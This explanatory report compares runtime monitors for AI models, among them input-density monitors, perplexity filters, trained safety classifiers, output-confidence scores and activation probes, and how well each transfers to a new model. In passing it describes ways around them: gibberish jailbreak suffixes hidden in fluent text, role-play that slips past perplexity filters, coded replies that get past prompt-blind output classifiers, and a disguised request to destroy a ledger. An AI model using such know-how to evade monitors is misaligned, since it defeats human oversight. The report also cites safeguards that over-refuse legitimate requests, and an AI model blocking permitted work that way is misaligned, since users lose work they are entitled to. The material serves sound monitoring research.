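# Runtime monitors for AI models: built for one model or usable on any

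## What a runtime monitor is and what it can read

A runtime monitor is a component that scores each input or output of a deployed AI model and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Depending on the product, the surrounding software may then discard the prediction, block the reply, pass the case to a slower check or call a person. Engineers build monitors because no test covers every input a neural network will receive. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) add in *Monitizer* that formal verification, a mathematical proof that the network behaves correctly, is essentially infeasible for networks of practical size.

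Some runtime monitors read only a model's input, output text or output probabilities, and can run outside the model. Others read the numbers inside the model, and each of these monitors is fitted to one particular network.

Azeem and colleagues give the example of a network trained to recognise traffic signs on photographs from Nevada. On the road, the camera may capture a sign in the rain, a European sign, or a billboard with an elephant on it. All three are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which means they are unlike the model's training data. The network labels each one as a type of traffic sign, which may well be correct for the sign in the rain but cannot be for the elephant. An OOD input therefore doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, and a useful monitor raises an alarm at the elephant without stopping the car whenever it rains.

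The language case comes from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). In a synthetic test conversation, a user asks an AI agent to resume a "billing offboarding run" and list the machines it can reach. Later the user asks for a "sanitization pass" that overwrites a financial ledger with random bytes so that nobody can recover it. The request is worded like routine IT housekeeping, but it would destroy records. A monitor that read the text, built on the language model Kimi K3, raised no alarm. A small classifier that read the agent's internal activations flagged the request, then the agent's reasoning and the command it issued. One selected conversation with simulated tools is weak evidence about which kind of monitor is better, but it fairly illustrates the decision a monitor has to make.

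### From input to output

A neural network turns an input into an output in steps called layers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels enters as 3,072 numbers. The first layer multiplies these by its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and adds the products in many combinations. It then applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing negative results with zero. The results are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as input. In an image network, early activations tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger shapes such as an octagon.

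The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each possible answer. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into output probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the logits for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit" are 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Softmax probabilities always add up to 100%, so the elephant also gets a distribution over traffic signs, possibly with a high probability for one of them. Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits, so logits of 15, 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities as 5, 2 and 1. This is one reason some monitors use the logits directly.

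Most image classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, applying the same weights at every position. Each layer produces a grid of activations, which usually gets coarser with depth until the network condenses it into a single vector. Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector of activations per token. Each layer updates that vector with information from other tokens through an operation called attention. For every token it writes, the model computes a new set of logits, one for each token in its vocabulary that could come next.

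A monitor for an image classifier has one set of activations per picture, while a monitor for a language model has a vector of activations for every token at every layer. The median test conversation in the study by Alfano and colleagues is about 19,000 tokens long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) keep the amount of data manageable by reading only one layer, from the middle of the model. They feed its vectors to a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Running the probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations while answering.

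### Scores, thresholds and error rates

In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, a probe computes a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. Many image monitors instead give familiar inputs high scores and raise an alarm when the score falls below τ. Flipping the sign makes the two conventions equivalent, and from here on a higher score means a more suspicious case. A few designs do not fit this scheme. For example, the box monitor has no single threshold to adjust, because it records the ranges that a layer's activations occupy on the training data and raises an alarm when new activations fall outside them.

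Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either. For example, two harmful requests might score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 then gives a recall of one half and a false-positive rate of one third. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm without reducing recall. A threshold of 0.35 catches both harmful requests but also flags the harmless one that scored 0.6.

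Researchers often want one number that does not depend on the threshold, and the usual choice is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate). It equals the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a bad case and S⁻ is the score of a harmless one. The example has six pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

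AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors but can be badly misleading about how one will perform in deployment. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested an activation monitor on an AI agent facing prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The monitor predicted whether the agent would carry out the instructions, with an AUROC of 0.92. With the threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out at least once. Gao regards 38 cases as slightly too few for a firm conclusion. This can happen when a few harmless cases score above every harmful one. A threshold high enough to exclude those harmless cases also excludes every harmful case, but the AUROC stays high because the harmful cases still score above the great majority of harmless ones.

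More broadly, Gao points out that an operator deploys a rule for combining scores as well as a score and a threshold. A long task gives a monitor many chances to raise an alarm. If each harmless step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a ten-step task has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of at least one false alarm. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token, per message or per conversation.

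### Rare events and the cost of false alarms

Even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm an operator with false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful requests and misses 10. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its 10,089 alarms are real.

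Perfect recall would hardly help, because it would add only ten hits and leave the 9,999 false alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to about 100, so nearly half of all alarms would be real. None of this affects the AUROC, which does not depend on how common the bad cases are.

Computer security researchers have long known about this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20 and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 records, a third of its alarms would be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% of the alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would no longer respond to them.

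The share of a monitor's alarms that are correct depends heavily on how rare violations are. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 8.6 violations of the company's harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns, or 86 per million, which is close to the figure in the example. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict misconduct before it happens, assumes a base rate of 8%. At that rate, the same monitor, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would be right in about 89% of its alarms. The 8% is a stand-in based on the share of user queries that are malicious, and for a general-purpose chat service the lower figure seems safer to plan around.

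Developers aim for rates far below 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer monitoring system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. At 0.05%, the million requests above would produce 500 alarms, of which at most 100 could be real.

Users can notice when a safeguard intervenes. In June 2026 a journalist asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?", and the safety filter switched the conversation to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including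 tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

Operators set a monitor's threshold on a sample of harmless traffic, but the same threshold can flag a different share of other harmless traffic. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of ordinary chat requests flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another. Alfano and colleagues saw the rate fall instead. Their threshold, chosen to flag at most 5% of deliberately difficult harmless conversations, flagged only 0.56% of everyday coding sessions. A monitor can therefore need a new threshold for new traffic even when the model is the same.

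### Three meanings of "model-agnostic"

Researchers and vendors call a monitor "model-agnostic" in three senses, and the claims are far from equally strong.

A monitor is most plainly usable on any model when it reads nothing from the model. The clearest example is an input-density monitor, which estimates how probable an input is under the training data and raises an alarm if it is improbable. Developers could build it before the model exists. A text monitor (a separate classifier or language model that reads the monitored model's text) also qualifies if it reads only the user's prompts. If it reads the replies too, it depends on the model, but only through text that any other language model could have produced.

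More often the word describes the procedure for building the monitor. The procedure runs on any suitable model, but each monitor it produces fits only one. Azeem and colleagues call a monitor without its settings a "monitor template", and their tool, Monitizer, tunes the template to a given network and dataset. The amount of tuning varies considerably. In Monitizer's catalogue, *Implemented Monitors*, a monitor that uses the highest output probability needs only a threshold. A monitor that measures the distance between an input's activations and those typical of each class also needs a choice of layers and weights for them, as well as statistics collected from the training data.

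The most demanding sense applies to the fitted monitor, which is what the recipe produces for one model. A fitted monitor is model-agnostic if an operator can attach it to a new model unchanged and get the same performance. Activation probes are not model-agnostic in this sense by default. If two models have activation vectors of different lengths, a probe built for one cannot accept input from the other. Even if the lengths match, the same position in the vector may mean different things in the two models. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, even for Sol and Terra, two members of the GPT-5.6 family that it released together. By contrast, its system for scanning messages uses a text-reading safety model as the second stage for all three models in the family.

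| Monitor | What it reads | Reads nothing from the model? | Same recipe for any model? | Fitted monitor works on a new model unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input density | The input | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the training data stay the same |
| Text monitor | Prompts, usually replies too | Only if it reads prompts alone | Yes, for models that handle text | Usually, though the threshold may need resetting |
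| Output confidence | Output probabilities or logits | No | Yes, if the model exposes them | The formula does; the threshold may not |
| Activation probe | Internal activations | No | Yes, with access to the internals | Not by default |

A monitor is black-box if it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, including output probabilities, and white-box if it uses activations. A single monitor can use both kinds of data. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor for small embedded devices, computes eight simple numbers while the network runs: two from the input, three from the activations and three from the output probabilities.

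An operator who expects to replace the model every few months has three broad options, each with its defenders. The first is to monitor only inputs, text or output probabilities, so that most of the monitor can be kept when the model is replaced. The second is to monitor the model's internals, which takes little compute and can give a signal that may be hard to recover from the text, but requires refitting the monitor for each new model. The third is to find a way to use a probe trained on one model's activations to monitor another model.

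## The case for watching only inputs and text

A monitor that reads only inputs and text can still be used when the model changes. It also works on closed models, because a company that rents a model over the internet can see the prompts and replies even if the developer keeps the weights and activations private. Developers can share the monitor without revealing anything about their models, and a safety team can improve it without changing the model.

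Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) make this case for Anthropic's text-reading safeguards in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A developer can add their classifiers without changing how it fine-tunes the guarded model, which they say makes the classifiers more flexible and easier to deploy. They also thought it unclear whether methods based on a model's internals could match the classifiers' robustness on their own. Anthropic has since combined the two approaches, and Cunningham and colleagues developed activation probes for the 2026 successor. This doesn't weaken the practical argument, which concerns how much of a monitor an operator can keep when the model changes.

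### Flagging improbable inputs

Input-density monitors take the idea furthest because they read nothing from the model. The basic proposal is to refuse to make a prediction when an input looks too improbable. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop for this proposal.

The engineer chooses a generative model, which defines a probability density p(x; θ) over all possible inputs, and trains it on the training inputs without their labels, adjusting the parameters θ to maximise the sum of log p(x; θ) over those inputs. The engineer then computes the score −log p(x; θ) for familiar inputs held back from training and sets a threshold, for example at the value that 5% of these scores exceed. In deployment, the monitor computes the same score for each new input and raises an alarm if it is above the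 threshold.

Three kinds of generative model dominate this literature. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and the product of these predictions is the probability of the image. Glow is a normalizing flow, meaning an invertible function f that turns an image into a vector z with a simple Gaussian density p_z. Its log-likelihood includes a correction for how much f stretches or compresses space around the image:

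log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates images from a smaller set of hidden variables, and engineers can only approximate its likelihood.

### When unfamiliar images look more likely

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and SVHN photographs averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so Glow rated the SVHN photographs as more likely by about 3,300 bits per image on average, even though it had not been trained on SVHN.

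The same thing happened with greyscale pictures. After training on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), Glow averaged 2.958 bits on new clothing images and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Models trained on CelebA (celebrity faces) and on ImageNet (a large, varied photo collection) also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than their own training data. PixelCNN and the VAE failed in the same way on the two pairs of datasets that Nalisnick and colleagues tried. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training early wouldn't help either.

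A monitor that raises an alarm only at low likelihoods would miss nearly all of these unfamiliar images. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers, so a density monitor can work well when the unfamiliar images are more varied than the familiar ones.

The CIFAR-10 model gave images of a single constant colour the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A density monitor on a car's camera might well accept the uniform grey frame from a blocked lens as normal.

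Nalisnick and colleagues traced the problem to simple pixel statistics. The house numbers in SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so the researchers say SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a simplified version of Glow, they derived an approximation that predicts SVHN's higher likelihood for any setting of the model's weights. They also found that making an image greyer could raise its likelihood.

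### Why the peak of the density is empty

High-dimensional geometry explains how an input can have a high density and still be nothing like the data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate it with a Gaussian distribution. Suppose familiar inputs are lists of 1,000 numbers, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density of an input is

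log p(x) = −500 log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖ is its distance from the origin. The density is therefore highest at the origin, where all 1,000 numbers are zero.

But the squared distance is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it comes to about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The distance itself is about √1000, or 31.6, and nearly all samples lie between 29.5 and 33.7 from the origin. The density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a typical sample, yet practically no sample falls near the origin because there is so little volume there. The volume at distance r grows in proportion to r⁹⁹⁹, which outweighs the fall in density until r reaches about 31.6.

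Suppose unfamiliar inputs come from a Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation. They lie about 15.8 from the origin, where ‖x‖²/2 is about 125 instead of 500. Their log-density is about 375 higher than that of familiar inputs, so a threshold on low density would flag essentially none of them, even though the monitor uses the exact density of the familiar data.

Something similar seems to happen with images. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates pictures resembling house numbers, even though it gives house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

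### Likelihood ratios and typicality tests

Researchers soon proposed repairs. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) worked on identifying bacteria from short pieces of DNA. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unidentified bacteria, so a classifier in use would constantly receive DNA from classes missing from its training data. They found that the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its share of the bases G and C, which does little to identify the bacterium it came from. Similarly, in pictures of clothing and digits, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of black background pixels.

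Their remedy was to train a second, "background" model on corrupted copies of the training data, in which random changes to individual pixels or bases destroy the meaningful patterns and leave the general statistics mostly intact. The monitor then scores an input by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

θ is the ordinary model and θ₀ is the background model. If both models represent the background equally well, it cancels out of the ratio, and a low ratio indicates that the input lacks the patterns specific to familiar data.

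With a version of PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.095, far worse than guessing, to 0.93. With a model trained on images of clothing, it raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 0.089 to 0.994. In the much harder DNA test, where the unfamiliar inputs were bacterial classes discovered after 2016, the ratio raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755. That still beat the 0.695 of a monitor based on the output probabilities of 20 classifiers. Ren and colleagues tuned the amount of corruption on other unfamiliar datasets, but they report that simulated ones can be used instead.

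The other main reply is the typicality test, which flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. In the 1,000-dimensional example, −log p(x) has a standard deviation of about 22 for familiar inputs. Its value is 500 below their average for an input at the origin and about 375 below it for samples from the narrower Gaussian, so the test would flag both.

Nalisnick and colleagues applied the test to batches of images, comparing the average −log p(x) of a batch with the average for the training data. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from familiar images held back from training. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of house-number batches containing two images and all of those containing ten. It wrongly flagged about 1% of familiar batches.

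The dependence on batch size is a serious limitation for a runtime monitor, which usually has to decide about one input at a time. The test sometimes failed even with large batches. When PixelCNN was trained on pictures of clothing, it gave pictures of letters in various typefaces almost the same distribution of likelihoods as the clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces had the same problem with CIFAR-10 photographs.

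### What later tests found

*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) includes a broader test of likelihood ratios, using a VAE trained on pictures of clothing. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports these AUROCs:

| Unfamiliar images | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.165 | 0.864 |
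| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 0.630 | 0.967 |
| NotMNIST (letters in various typefaces) | 0.979 | 0.965 |
| Omniglot (characters from many alphabets) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 1.000 | 0.929 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.998 | 0.546 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ratio fixed the monitor's failure on digits but left it little better than guessing on house numbers, which the plain likelihood had detected almost perfectly. Ren and colleagues had used a different kind of generative model, which may explain part of the loss. Even so, an operator who does not know what unfamiliar inputs will look like cannot tell from these results which score to use. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods that train on corrupted inputs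 as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones also fail on certain datasets.

Researchers disagree about why density fails, which matters because better generative models should solve the problem if the current ones are merely inaccurate. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the failure to inaccurate models and questions the explanation based on typicality. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) finds that normalizing flows fail because they learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, which is much the same in photographs of very different things.

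*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes a more general version of the typicality test that worked well where likelihood had failed. The paper concludes that the earlier failures are not clear evidence of inaccurate models. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) emphasizes intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways images near a given image can vary. Simple images can have a high density and still almost never be generated, because the region they occupy is so thin. A monitor with separate thresholds for likelihood and intrinsic dimension clearly outperformed one that used likelihood alone.

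*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) gives a more basic reason for doubt, since density depends on how an engineer represents the data. Suppose an input x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 throughout, so no value looks more suspicious than another. If the engineer stores y = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y), which is lowest at y = 1. The monitor now treats inputs near 1 as the most suspicious, although the data contain the same information.

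Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show that an inaccurate density model can detect unfamiliar inputs better than the true density. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers drawn from a Gaussian centred on 0, and unfamiliar inputs are drawn from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also flags very negative numbers. Moving the centre of the density model far to the left makes it fit the data badly but raises the AUROC to about 0.92, because the score now increases with the input. The best score compares an input's likelihood under the two distributions, and the density of the familiar data gives only one of those likelihoods.

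Li and colleagues found the same lack of connection in practice. Among normalizing flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, those that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs. Li and colleagues also tried a diffusion transformer, a much newer kind of image generator, with its training loss as the score, and it failed to detect unfamiliar images too. Better generative models alone therefore seem unlikely to solve the problem.

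Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which unfamiliar inputs are relevant. Intuitively, for any monitor, there could be a source of unfamiliar inputs that produces only inputs the monitor lets through. A density monitor can still be useful to an engineer who knows that the likely problems are noise and unusually cluttered scenes. But low density seems too unreliable to be the only test for a car that might encounter anything.

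### Perplexity filters

For a language model, fitting a density to the training data is seldom an option, because the data are enormous and developers rarely publish them. A perplexity filter uses a separate language model q to measure how predictable a prompt is as ordinary text. For a prompt of N tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/N) Σ log q(x_t | x_<t))

where x_t is a token and x_<t stands for the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, q was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter raises an alarm when the perplexity exceeds a threshold. It is a density monitor for text, with an adjustment for length.

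A perplexity filter is well suited to catching attacks such as GCG, in which a program searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The string often looks like gibberish. If a 20-token request has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token gibberish suffix has a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 316. Hiding the same suffix in 380 tokens of ordinary text lowers the perplexity to about 26. A filter can counter this by computing perplexity over short windows and using the highest value.

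A harmful request in fluent English easily passes a perplexity filter, because perplexity measures only how surprising the words are. Role-play and polite paraphrases pass for the same reason. Serial numbers, code fragments and languages that q handles poorly can cause false alarms. A perplexity filter is therefore a useful check for one kind of attack but a poor detector of harmful requests in general.

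### Trained safety classifiers

Text monitors that classify meaning avoid this problem. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a language model to classify both users' prompts and an assistant's replies. The classifier's prompt contains the list of prohibited categories, so an operator can change the list without retraining. Meta published the weights, so any developer can run the classifier alongside their own chat model.

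Sharma and colleagues built their classifiers from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules describing permitted and prohibited content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibit instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. They used a language model without safety training to write prompts and replies for each category, then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and wrapping them in known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They also added a large amount of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new training data.

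One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the reply as the model writes it. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate crosses a threshold. Sharma and colleagues trained it with the loss

L = λ·L_next-token + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

where y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, p_t is the estimate after token t, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. The next-token term, with weight λ, keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model. During training they gradually replaced p_t with the highest estimate so far, because in deployment a single high estimate ends the reply for good.

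The output classifier does not read the prompt, so a user could agree on a code with the model and get a reply that looks harmless. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes.

Paid volunteers attacked their prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that extracts detailed answers to nearly all the prohibited questions. One early report looked like a successful attack until the team found that the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier triggered. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict for real use.

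The improved system used smaller classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. The guarded model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in a test set that included methods absent from the training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the rise was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

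### Prompted monitors and changes of model

An operator can also skip the training and ask a capable language model whether a conversation breaks the rules. This kind of prompted monitor needs only a written policy, so an operator can deploy it the same day. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with three prompted monitors built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one with instructions alone, one that reasoned step by step and one with 32 examples in its prompt. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of the three, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less to run. Prompted monitors can now run on much stronger models, but the operator must still pay for a second large model to read every conversation. This report later compares them with activation probes, which cost far less.

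The same experiments support the claim that a developer can improve a text monitor without changing the model it guards. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, more training data and more varied examples all generally improved detection.

The Haiku classifiers offer weaker evidence that a text monitor will work on any model. They guarded a different model, but both were versions of Claude, and Anthropic's own models wrote the training examples. Replies from another model family might differ in length, style or how they refuse requests, which could shift the classifier's scores. The cleanest test would run the same classifier, at the same threshold, on several families' replies to the same prompts and compare recall and false-positive rates. An operator can run a small version of this test before switching models, which is still much easier than building a new monitor.

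### What the input leaves open

A monitor that uses only the input has no information about how a particular model will handle it. In the traffic-sign example, one network may classify a sign correctly in heavy rain while another misclassifies it. The photograph is the same in both cases, so an input-density monitor gives it the same score.

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of inputs, and on 10% of inputs exactly one of them is right. A monitor that uses only the input and a fixed threshold must raise an alarm for both models or neither, so on each of those inputs it is wrong about one of them. Averaged over the two models, it is wrong in at least 5% of cases, no matter how good its density model is or how large its training set.

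Language models raise the same difficulty. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the jailbreak attempts without any classifier. A monitor that reads only the prompt cannot tell which attempts the model would refuse anyway, and the answer may change with the next version. A monitor that also reads the replies partly avoids this problem because it can judge what the model has written, but only after the model starts writing.

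## The case for watching the model's output confidence

The case for monitoring a classifier's output probabilities is that they already contain much of the signal a monitor needs. Every classifier in this literature produces them, so the same formula works for all of them, and the engineer doesn't have to train anything or see the model's internal layers. Unlike a monitor that reads only the input, one that reads output probabilities can respond differently to two models given the same photograph. This helps if the model that is wrong is also less sure of its answer.

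### The highest probability

The simplest of these monitors uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the model gives to its top answer. The monitor's score is

score(x) = 1 − max_i p_i

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested output confidence on image, text and speech systems. It detected the classifier's own mistakes with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which is harder and has 100 classes. For a small network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, the AUROC was 0.82.

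The same score also detected unfamiliar inputs. Its AUROC was 0.95 when a CIFAR-10 classifier was given photographs of scenes. Its worst result was 0.61, for a network that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel considered the weblogs unusually close to the training data.

The probabilities overstated how likely the answers were to be correct. Wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had an average top probability of 80%, and the digit classifier gave random noise a top probability of 91%. The monitor still worked because correct answers usually had even higher probabilities.

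Those networks are a decade old, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the method as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat, and as evidence that a detector doesn't necessarily need a density model.

### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards:

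E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(z_i)

This is the energy, and high values are suspicious. The logarithm without its minus sign is called the log-sum-exp.

Suppose a classifier gives one input the logits (8, 2, 1) and another the logits (4, 3.5, 3). The top probabilities are 0.997 and 0.506, and the log-sum-exps are 8.00 and 4.68, so the second input is more suspicious by both measures. The two measures can also disagree. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network gave a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number top probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99. Their energies (the negative log-sum-exps) were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to separate.

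*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compared the energy score with the top probability on a CIFAR-10 network and six collections of unfamiliar images, using thresholds that gave false alarms on 5% of familiar images. The energy score raised average recall from 49% to 67%, but on CIFAR-100 only from 20% to 26%. The top probability still had the higher AUROC on two of the six collections in the CIFAR-10 test, at 0.885 against 0.852 for textures and 0.919 against 0.910 for house numbers. These results all come from one architecture. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review recommended acceptance but encouraged tests on more architectures and on data other than images.

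Adding 4 to each of the second set of logits gives (8, 7.5, 7). The top probability is still 0.506, but the log-sum-exp rises from 4.68 to 8.68. By the energy score, this less confident prediction now looks more familiar than the confident one.

By the same arithmetic, an energy threshold set for one model may not work for another. Suppose a second model is identical to the first except that it adds 4 to every logit. The two models give the same probabilities for every input. On the first model, a threshold of −6 flags the less confident prediction, which has an energy of −4.68, and passes the more confident one, at −8.00. On the second model, the energies are −8.68 and −12.00, so the monitor passes both.

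Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because the usual loss for a classifier is −log p for the right answer, and adding a constant to all the logits leaves it unchanged. Liu and colleagues justify the energy score by relating it to the probability density of the inputs, but the loss alone doesn't determine that relationship. If energy did follow density exactly, it would presumably have the same trouble with simple images that density monitors have.

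A threshold on the top probability still works if a constant is added to every logit, but not if the logits are rescaled. A model with logits half as large would give the same answers on both inputs, but its top probabilities would be 0.926 and 0.419 instead of 0.997 and 0.506. An operator who flags everything below 0.95 would then get a false alarm on the first input.

### Calibration and ranking

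A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort N predictions into bins B_m by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

If two models are both well calibrated, a confidence threshold of 0.9 means the same thing on each, because a prediction right at the threshold has a 10% chance of being wrong.

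Calibration doesn't make a monitor good at catching errors, though. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, imagine two models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Its ECE is 0, but its confidence is useless for finding its mistakes (AUROC 0.5). Model B is right 40% of the time, and reports 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. Its ECE is 0.40, but its AUROC is 1, so a threshold of 0.5 catches every error.

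### How calibration varies between image models

The accepted view of image models' calibration has changed with nearly every generation. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration was getting worse as classification error fell, and researchers came to expect large, accurate networks to be overconfident.

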